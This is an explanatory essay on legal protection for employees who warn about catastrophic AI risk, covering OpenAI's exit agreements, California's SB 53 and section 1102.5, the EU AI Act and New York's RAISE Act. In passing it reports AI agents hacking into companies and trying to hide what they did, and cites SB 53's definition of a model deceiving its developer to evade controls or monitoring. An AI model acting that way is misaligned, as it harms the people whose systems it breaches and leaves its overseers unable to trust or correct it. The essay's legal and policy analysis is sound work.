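# Whistleblowing on catastrophic AI risk: which disclosures should be protected, and what the employee must believe

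## How whistleblower protection works and why AI risk strains it

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it from inside an organization, usually as an employee. Whistleblower protection laws forbid the employer to punish that person. Legislators have mostly written these laws with lawbreaking in mind. For example, if a bookkeeper finds fraud and tells the authorities, the company may not fire her for it. Employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems can face a harder case, in which a danger might kill a great many people but breaks no law. This raises the questions of whether the law should protect employees who warn someone about such a danger, and how sure they need to be. Lawmakers began to take up these questions in earnest after May 2024, when the public learned about the agreements that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT,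 had been asking departing employees to sign.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The journalist Kelsey Piper broke the story in Vox on May 17. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison copied onto his blog, she described an agreement that barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

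OpenAI's paperwork combined a nondisclosure clause, which requires the signer to keep confidential information secret, with a non-disparagement clause, which bars the signer from saying anything negative. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI's non-disparagement clause would have covered even criticism based on facts that were already public.

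Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he roughly estimated that it was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. By refusing, he kept the right to criticize OpenAI, though he still owed it the confidentiality he had promised on joining.

He later described the decision to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He and his wife talked it over for a while, asked friends and took legal advice. Some colleagues had signed on their last day without reading the whole thing: the threat to the equity stood near the top, the ban on criticism a couple of pages further on. One powerful argument for signing was that OpenAI would never dare to enforce the clause, so he could sign and criticize the company anyway, and he imagines that many people reasoned this way. He also didn't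 know whether the clause was standard practice. (Such clauses are fairly common in the industry, he said, but a company more normally offers a bonus in exchange, where OpenAI threatened pay that its staff had already earned.)

Looking back, Kokotajlo thought he had been more afraid than he needed to be, especially of accidentally breaking the law. He asked for a modest change, making it clearly legal to tell the government about a dangerous project. He thinks that alone would lead some employees to do so, even without protection from retaliation. This is one person's recollection, and he refused to sign, so it is weak evidence about the people who signed.

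OpenAI backed down within a week. A day after the Vox story, its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the clause existed, but said that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about it and should have (Davies, 2024, *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*). On May 23 OpenAI sent former employees a memo, seen by CNBC, saying that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and to release people from existing non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual." That exception is presumably why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of past employees rather than all of them.

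OpenAI dropped the clause because of an outcry. The law that had allowed the clause did not change, as LawAI observed, so another employer could try the same thing.

### What a protection statute has to settle

Legislators who do not want to rely on public outcry have to decide which people to protect, what those people may report, what they must believe, and whom they may tell.

Some whistleblower statutes protect only "employees", which excludes contractors and volunteers. LawAI considers this a poor fit for AI, where outside firms and unpaid advisers may test a model and discover a new danger.

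Whistleblower statutes usually protect reports that a law or regulation has been violated. A few also protect reports of hazards. Railroad workers, for example, can report hazardous safety conditions, and in some industries the protection holds even if the hazard breaks no rule. A report that meets a statute's conditions is a protected disclosure, and the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, threats, loss of pay or equity, and other punishment.

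Protection also depends on the employee's state of mind. Legislators generally don't require proof, because an employee typically sees only part of what the company is doing and has to infer the rest. If the law protected only people who turned out to be right, it would protect hardly anyone. The common test is reasonable belief, which means that the employee actually holds the belief and that a person with the same knowledge and experience could reasonably hold it, even if it proves wrong. California's wording is "reasonable cause to believe." Other statutes require good faith, which means an honest belief or an honest motive, depending on the statute. Where good faith is the only requirement for the employee's state of mind, it is usually easier to meet than reasonable belief.

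Finally, protection depends on who receives the report. Statutes usually protect reports to a government agency, and many also protect reports to the employee's own managers. Reports to journalists and campaign groups may not be protected, so an employee can give the same true and alarming information to an agency and a journalist and be protected only for telling the agency.

These answers trade off against each other. A legislature worried about leaks can let employees report more kinds of danger but require them to report only to a secure government office. LawAI suggests this kind of arrangement for AI.

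### How a retaliation claim runs

Suppose a researcher loses her job after raising an alarm, and sues. She has to show that she made a protected disclosure, which depends on all four questions above. She also has to show that her employer punished her and that the punishment was connected to the disclosure, because an employer may still fire a whistleblower for unrelated misconduct such as theft.

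The connection between the disclosure and the retaliation is often hard to prove, since few managers write down that they fired someone for speaking up. Much therefore depends on who has to prove what. Under section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code, the employee must show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the decision, even if it was not the main reason. If she succeeds, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same step anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that this test governs claims under the state's general whistleblower statute, so the employee does not have to prove that the employer's stated reason is a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. Other statutes place more of the burden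 of proof on the employee.

A whistleblower who wins her case typically gets money for the harm she suffered, or her job back. Depending on the statute, she brings the case through a lawsuit or a complaint to a government agency.

A dispute at OpenAI in the fall of 2026 shows how much each step can matter. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff suspected the three of leaking details of OpenAI's model designs to an outside safety researcher, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their messages to disappear. The company fired them a week later. The three say they had been raising concerns inside the company about new designs that could make AI systems more capable but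 harder to understand or control.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out," according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The researchers call this a pretext. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. He had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of a hack by OpenAI's own agents. Balesni denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's complaint against her concerned access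 to an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

Both sides agree that the three were punished but disagree about why. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI declines to discuss individual cases in detail and the three say they never received a written explanation. But a court might not need to settle it either. California's general statute covers reports to the government or within the company, and METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. Even if Korbak's account is accurate and he could prove exactly why OpenAI fired him, he could still lose because his conversations with METR were not protected disclosures. His internal warnings went to permitted recipients, but the statute would protect them only if he had reasonable cause to believe that they revealed a violation of law, and a worry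 about a model design that is hard to monitor does not obviously reveal one.

### The American patchwork

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead protected them one industry or subject at a time. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railroad employees who report safety violations, the Food Safety Modernization Act similarly protects people who process and transport food, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects workers who file complaints with the federal workplace safety agency. An AI researcher who wants federal protection has to find a statute that covers the subject of her complaint.

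OpenAI staff tried this in 2024, when they complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, about the company's non-disclosure agreements (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). The SEC has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. Senator Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. Going to the SEC was sensible, but it depended on a rule that exists to protect investors. An employee with a safety worry and no securities violation to report would have got little from that rule.

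State law fills some of the gaps. California's matters most because most leading AI companies are headquartered there. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company. Colleagues in other states may have weaker state protection.

Besides the statutes, the common law, which judges have developed case by case, gives whistleblowers some protection. American employers can by default dismiss a worker for any reason or none. Courts have made an exception for dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, and this often covers whistleblowing when the disclosure serves public safety or law enforcement. However, the exception varies from state to state, and LawAI warns that even with a lawyer's help an employee often cannot predict whether it will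 apply. This is a serious defect because employees need to know whether they are protected before they speak.

Contract law and trade secret law, by contrast, discourage disclosure. Contract law generally lets people sign away their rights, and although courts sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a whistleblower, the prospect of a lawsuit still deters people from speaking. Some statutes address this by declaring such waivers void. Trade secret law lets companies sue employees who wrongly disclose commercially valuable secrets, and prosecutors can sometimes bring charges. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law." An employee who gives the government confidential test results because they frighten her, but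 who suspects no violation, does not have that immunity.

### Dangers that no law forbids

Much of the patchwork, then, depends on illegality, and the first problem with AI is that dangerous conduct may be legal. LawAI gives the example of a company whose internal tests show that its model, after a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get around the model's safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. If that breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect the employee who ran the tests and reports the results.

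Often the employee will not know whether a company's conduct breaks the law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company that releases a model capable of planning cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Its safeguards are weak, and the company misstates the test results in public. They suggest that after a disaster an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction under some broad criminal statute, but nobody could be sure beforehand. They compare Napster, the music-sharing service that started in 1999. By the time courts had ruled on it, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not reverse rulings in the successors' favor until 2005. An employee deciding whether to speak up about an AI risk cannot wait six years to learn whether the conduct was illegal. The paper's hypothetical predates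 California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which forbids some false statements about catastrophic risk, so the legal gap is now somewhat smaller than they suggest.

AI also makes it harder to say when a belief is reasonable. A railroad worker who reports a cracked rail can point to past derailments caused by cracked rails. The AI employee has a test result and must guess whether the safeguards would fail outside the laboratory, whether someone who meant harm would try, and whether the model's help would make the difference. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. The three researchers' worry about new model designs is even less direct, because a system doesn't harm anyone just by being hard to monitor. Experts inside one company can look at the same evidence and disagree; OpenAI's research leaders describe its daily safety debates as "often spirited and highly critical."

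Such warnings can prove correct. According to KJZZ, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods) hacked into companies over the summer of 2026 and tried to hide what they had done. An employee who had predicted this a few years earlier might have had trouble persuading a judge that the fear was reasonable.

Views on which disclosures the law should protect fall roughly into four positions. The violation standard protects only reports that someone has broken, or is breaking, a law or regulation. The critical-harm standard, which California adopted in SB 53 in 2025, also protects warnings about lawful conduct if the feared harm passes a very high threshold, such as mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The danger standard, proposed in May 2025 in the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act bill, protects warnings of any "substantial and specific danger"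 to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The broadest position would protect any concern about risk that an employee raises in good faith, which is close to what current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for in their 2024 "right to warn" letter.

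## Protecting only reports that the law was broken

The violation standard, which leaves warnings about lawful dangers unprotected, has many precedents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites a survey of several jurisdictions, including the United States and the European Union, which found that many protections across sectors focus on lawbreaking.

Published defenses of this standard are hard to find in the AI debate. Few companies would want to argue in public that they should be free to fire someone for warning of a disaster that would break no law, and whistleblower protection has been relatively easy to support. LawAI noted in 2025 that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, approved of SB 53. The case for the standard therefore has to draw on how existing statutes work and on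 points that supporters of broader protection concede.

### Why require a violation?

Every useful technology carries some danger, and in a democracy it is the legislature's job to decide how much is acceptable. If legislators have considered a danger and left the conduct lawful, a company arguably should not have to keep employing someone who works against a decision it was entitled to make. California's legislators made a choice of this kind. After the veto of SB 1047, they passed a much narrower bill, which an analysis for the California Legislature describes as a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. They did not forbid companies to release dangerous models.

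But an employee who tells an official about a danger does not decide anything, since the company can still release the model and the official can still decline to act. Legislators can also protect such warnings, and in some states they have, so respect for the legislature is no reason to prefer the violation standard to the others.

A better argument is that this rule is predictable. A company can read a statute in advance and train its managers to follow it, but it is much harder to predict which worries about an untested technology a judge will later accept as a real danger. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) favors broader protection but concedes this point in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It calls catastrophic risk a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and fears that employees who cannot tell whether they meet it will keep quiet. The rule is less predictable where the law itself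 is vague, as it was in Bullock and Arnold's example of the cyberattack model.

Officials may also be unable to act on a report of frightening but lawful conduct, whereas the attorney general can sue a company that has missed a legal deadline. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, that the state's Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could wreck her career for a report that nobody acts on. This is a serious problem, but it is as much a reason to give officials more power as to protect fewer reports.

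Finally, the violation standard reduces the risk of leaking trade secrets and dangerous information, because it protects fewer disclosures. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign powers reproduce it. However, legislators can guard against leaks by restricting who may receive reports, without requiring a violation.

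### Section 1102.5 in detail

For example, California's general whistleblower statute (Labor Code section 1102.5) protects an employee who discloses information if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or noncompliance with a local, state or federal rule or regulation. Courts have had to decide how mistaken she can be and still be protected.

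She may tell a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She may also testify before a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. She is protected whether or not reporting is part of her job. This particularly helps staff at AI companies, because a safety tester is paid to find and report problems, and her employer might otherwise argue that she was only doing her job.

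Some of the protection applies before she has said anything. The employer may not punish her because it believes she might make a disclosure, because she made one in an earlier job, or because a family member made one. It also may not adopt a rule or policy that prevents employees from reporting.

The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation of the law, but here it omits the phrase about reasonable cause. On a literal reading, an employee who reasonably but wrongly thinks a project is illegal is safer reporting it than refusing to work on it.

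For AI, the exception for trade secrets may be the most important limit. The section does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information, and a company could well claim that unpublished test results are trade secrets. The federal immunity for confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking would protect the tester from a trade secret lawsuit, but not from being fired. How much the exception matters depends on how broadly judges read it.

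Section 1102.5 also leaves out contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI, though one who works full time for a single company might persuade a court that she is an employee. The state's civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is tiny for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee, who can seek damages and attorney's fees, is a more serious threat.

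### The European list of fields

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in a list of fields. Koivula and Koch, in a guide on a Future of Life Institute website about the EU's AI Act, give the list as follows:

- public procurement
- financial services, and the prevention of money laundering and terrorist financing
- product safety and transport safety
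- environmental protection and nuclear safety
- food and feed safety, and public health
- consumer protection
- privacy, data protection, and the security of network and information systems

A report about AI could already fit under product safety or data protection, for example if a model leaked its users' medical records, but the Directive's list doesn't mention AI itself. Article 87 of the AI Act closed this gap by applying the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act (the full text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The extension took effect on August 2, 2026, the day the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act, according to the Commission.

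The Directive's belief test resembles California's. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information was true when she reported it and that it showed a violation within the Directive's scope. The Directive is otherwise more generous. Koivula and Koch explain that she may also report an attempt to get around a law, which helps when a company designs its conduct to stay just inside the rules. The Directive also covers contractors, suppliers, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and former workers. It lets a whistleblower reveal a trade secret if that is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. However, the Directive excludes certain national security matters.

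An employee's protection under the directive depends on where she works, because each member state must write the directive into its own law. The deadline was December 2021, and by July 2025 every member state had adopted a law. However, the Commission found in a 2024 report that several states needed to improve their laws, including the subjects they cover and their protections against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also expected some states to be slow to add the AI Act.

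The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in late November 2025. Pingen (2026) notes in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that it is for people with a professional connection to the companies concerned, including contractors and shareholders, and that they may report anonymously. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions without giving their names. For the first eight months, the AI Office was inviting reports that the AI Act extension did not yet protect. The Commission acknowledged this gap and stressed the tool's strong encryption, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

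The AI Act also gives insiders more to report than most laws do. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

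The duty to mitigate systemic risks matters most for catastrophes, because it can make failing to control a danger illegal in itself. An employee who reports the danger is then also reporting a violation. How broad the violation standard is therefore depends on what else the legislature has forbidden. The standard can also narrow, as it did when the EU pushed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems back to 2027 and employees lost the chance to report breaches of those duties in the meantime. Koivula and Koch add that it is unclear whether the Directive protects reports of risks from models that a company uses only internally.

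### What SB 53 lets any employee report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires companies to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have written, and tell the truth about it. California has no general duty to mitigate systemic risks. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have additional duties.

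| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | A breach that an employee might report |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," a written plan for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Managers skip a safety review that the framework requires |
| Review the framework yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Large developers | The company loosens a safeguard without announcing it |
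| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | The report leaves out an assessment |
| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | The company stops sending them |
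| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Managers decide to keep an incident quiet |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers; for large ones this extends to statements about following the framework | An executive says that the company ran tests it never ran |

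SB 53 separately protects covered employees who report these breaches to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. But the California Legislature preserved everyone else's right to report the same breaches under section 1102.5. A salesperson or an accountant who learns that the company has concealed an incident can therefore go to a government agency with the same general protection as a safety researcher. Covered employees still have some advantages. Their separate protection has no exception for trade secrets, and SB 53 bars a developer from using a contract to stop them from making disclosures that section 1102.5 protects.

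These duties address the worry that officials would have nothing to enforce, at least for large developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from those developers. SB 53 provides no such penalty for smaller frontier developers, even if they lie about catastrophic risk or fail to report an incident.

The duty to report incidents is less useful for advance warnings. Under the Legislature's definition, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and catastrophic harm counts only once it has happened. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. So an employee who thinks a disaster is coming usually has no unreported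 incident to complain about until people are hurt.

### What New York adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's, and it applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

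New York's main addition for whistleblowers is a shorter deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. An employee who knows on the fifth day that her company has told nobody may have a violation to report in New York but not in California. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul counted the 72 hours from the developer's own determination that an incident had occurred. A company that delays that determination might never miss the deadline. For incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York has the same 24-hour rule as California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out both this rule and the definition of an incident.

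Legislators dropped the whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York workers have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which the Institute for Law & AI considers broader than California's because it covers contractors and some dangers that break no law. A Californian could argue that a missed New York deadline counts under California's Section 1102.5, which refers to a "state or federal statute" without naming the state, but she could not be sure of winning.

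In 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal, Mondaq reports. Besides the RAISE Act, she named the state's data-security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with hacking, as possible grounds for action. Some AI dangers can therefore be reported as violations of older laws, especially when an AI system breaks into somebody's computers.

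### The biological-weapon test

The employee in LawAI's example tested a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and saw her company release it anyway. She takes the results to a state official. Since SB 53, whether section 1102.5 protects her depends largely on what her company has written.

Suppose it is a large developer whose framework promised to withhold any such model until stronger safeguards were ready. Releasing the model breaks the framework, breaking the framework breaks SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects her report. It would also protect her if the company had told the public that the tests found nothing alarming. (SB 53 excuses false statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, but a company that had read her results would struggle to show this.)

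Now suppose the company is candid. Its framework says managers will weigh a model's biological risks against its benefits and may decide to release it. They weigh them, release the model, and publish an accurate summary of the tests. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no incident to report. The tester may be more frightened than before, but she has no breach to report either, so under the violation standard the company may fire her. She would have more protection if the company had lied about the danger.

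A real case would probably be less clear. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets or public safety, and details about making biological weapons are an obvious thing to redact. If the tester finds her results missing from the published summary, she may not know whether the company broke the law or redacted them lawfully. The company must describe and justify its redactions as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, so an unexplained gap would give her better grounds for suspicion. If she works for a smaller frontier developer, she has even less basis for suspecting a violation, because the company doesn't need a framework and its transparency report doesn't have to mention catastrophic risk.

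In Europe she would have a stronger case. If her employer must mitigate systemic risks and has released the model with weak safeguards, she could reasonably believe that the release itself is a violation. In California she might still be protected by SB 53's clause on catastrophic risk, provided she is a covered employee, but that clause protects more than reports of violations.

Legislators can close this gap only if they know about the danger. A defender of the violation standard could say that they should ban the release of such a model if it is intolerable, so that any report of a release would be a report of lawbreaking. But the results exist only inside the company, and the tester's report may be the only way for legislators to learn that they need a new law. California's lawmakers seem to have understood this, since they authorized the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services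 to pass covered employees' reports to the Legislature and the governor. The violation standard works well for dangers that lawmakers have already regulated but badly for new ones, and most of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers would be new.

### Protecting reports of broken company policy

A legislature might fill part of this gap by protecting employees who report that a company has broken its own safety policy. The employer could still know the rule in advance, having written it. The idea came up in a March 2025 draft by the Joint California Policy Working Group, the expert panel that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The panel discussed protecting reports of conduct that poses a risk but breaks no law, and described such conduct as violating company policies.

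Bullock and Arnold (2025), commenting on the draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, worried that readers would take the breach of policy as a requirement for protection. They argued that such a requirement would reward weak policies, because each safety promise a company made would give its employees another kind of breach to report, and a company that promised nothing could fire anyone who complained. They also called the limitation highly unusual, and said that protection under existing laws covering warnings about lawful dangers depends on how serious and how likely the danger is.

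In the final report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues describe actions that "may clearly pose a risk and violate company policies" yet break no law, such as releasing a model without following the company's safety protocol. They suggest that policymakers consider covering a broader range of activities, perhaps by borrowing ideas of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. The most natural reading is that a breach of policy is one example of dangerous but lawful conduct. Bullock and Arnold had asked the panel to delete the phrase about company policies or say plainly that it was not a requirement, but the final report does neither.

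SB 53 has since made much of this practical for large developers. They must now comply with their own frameworks, so a company that breaks its policy on catastrophic risk breaks the law, and any California employee may report it. Bullock and Arnold's objection still applies. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework has to address, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside evaluators, so a company has to promise something. But it only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and it can do so vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found them too vague to tell whether the companies had kept their commitments. The same vagueness would make it hard for an employee to show reasonable cause to believe that her company had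 broken a commitment.

It is unknown whether companies write vaguer frameworks because they fear whistleblowers. The $1 million penalty for breaking a framework already gives them a reason to promise less, and protecting employees who report the breach probably adds only a little to that incentive. The greater harm is that employees lose protection whenever their company's framework promises too little for anyone to catch the company breaking it.

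## Protecting warnings of catastrophic or critical harm

The biological-weapon tester whose company was candid had nothing illegal to report. Since SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, she can still take her results to California's attorney general, and her employer may not punish her for it. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, requires her to have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a very large danger arising in one of a few listed ways. A danger that might kill twenty people doesn't meet this critical-harm standard.

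### The case for a high threshold

A defender of a high threshold could argue that the employer's case weakens as the possible harm grows, so the law can consistently protect reports of some lawful but dangerous conduct while excluding most of it. Companies constantly take lawful risks that their employees disagree about, and managers have a fair claim to settle most of those disagreements. That claim is very weak when the outcome could be an epidemic, because the people who would die have no say in the decision and no court could compensate them. A high threshold limits the law's interference to cases where hardly anyone would take the employer's side.

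The threshold also limits how much confidential material leaves the company, because fewer employees have a protected reason to take it to an official. But SB 53 has other safeguards for secrets. It limits whom employees may report to. The final text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), also exempts their reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing them on. These safeguards would work equally well for a warning about twenty deaths, so secrecy is a weak reason for the threshold.

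A stronger rationale for protecting only covered employees comes from the Institute for Law & AI, which expects the restriction to produce better-informed reports because the people responsible for the worst risks are usually best placed to judge them. An official can't easily check a frightening claim about an unreleased model, so it helps if the claim comes from someone who ran the tests. Too many minor warnings could also overwhelm the few officials who handle them. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood on September 2, the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the rules.

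Supporters can also point out that this standard became law. SB 53 passed the state Senate 37–0, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed it for combining safety duties and whistleblower protections with flexibility for developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found a similar pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

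This is weak evidence that SB 53 needed the high threshold to pass. SB 1047 also had a high threshold for whistleblowers, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill applied strict standards to the largest models regardless of how they were used. The threshold also did not satisfy the industry groups that disliked SB 53's whistleblower section.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a nearly final version of the bill, reproduces a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. The letter is one of the few public defenses of the violation standard. The groups argued that whistleblower laws are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal" so that everyone knows what they cover, and that researchers working in novel settings may disagree significantly about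 what counts as a risk. They considered "specific and substantial danger" subjective even with the catastrophic threshold. They also thought existing law was good enough, citing a Labor Code section on unsafe working conditions, though that section is little help to someone whose employer's product endangers people outside the workplace.

### How the wording changed

SB 1047 would have let employees tell the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking the bill's rules. It would also have protected a warning that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had complied with every law. But a company could argue that good safeguards or great benefits made a large risk reasonable, so an employee would have had to judge whether the risk was justified as well as how serious it was. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material" risk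 instead of an unreasonable one.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act protected employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower provisions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators later dropped those provisions, plausibly because New York needed them less than California did. New York's broader general law protects warnings of significant harm to even a single person, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, so a special clause about mass casualties would have added little.

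SB 53's own clause went through several versions.

| Text | What the warning had to concern | Whom the clause protected |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | An "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm," with or without a breach of the law | Employees, including some contractors |
| SB 53, early draft | A "critical risk," meaning a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, in one of four ways | Employees, contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers |
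| SB 53 on September 2, 2025 | A "critical risk," with the threshold now at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Employees and contractors |
| SB 53 as signed | A "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a "catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in one of three ways | Covered employees only |

The final clause halves the number of casualties required but is narrower than the early draft in most other ways. Amendments in early September removed contractors, one of several changes that the Committee says were meant to address opponents' concerns. An employee now needs grounds to believe in a specific and substantial danger as well as a catastrophic risk. The listed causes of that risk are narrower too. According to LawAI, the early draft listed cyberattacks as a cause in their own right, and counted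 a crime committed by a model if humans had intervened only to a limited extent. In the final text, both count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision."

One change did help employees. The early draft forbade any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented whistleblowing, and LawAI warned that this probably wouldn't cover a nondisclosure agreement between the company and an individual. The final clause also forbids contracts that prevent whistleblowing.

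### What the employee must believe

Under section 1107.1, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety and that this danger comes from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to prove that more than 50 people will die, but she does need some basis for believing that each part of the long definition of catastrophic risk is met.

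Her employer must be a frontier developer. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only two companies publicly known to have trained a model with enough computing power to qualify, OpenAI and xAI, although Anthropic also describes itself as a frontier developer. Someone at a company that keeps its computing power secret may not know whether the section applies to her. The California Legislature tied the company's safety duties to "frontier" models, but the whistleblower clause covers dangers from any of its "foundation" models, a broader category that includes smaller general-purpose systems.

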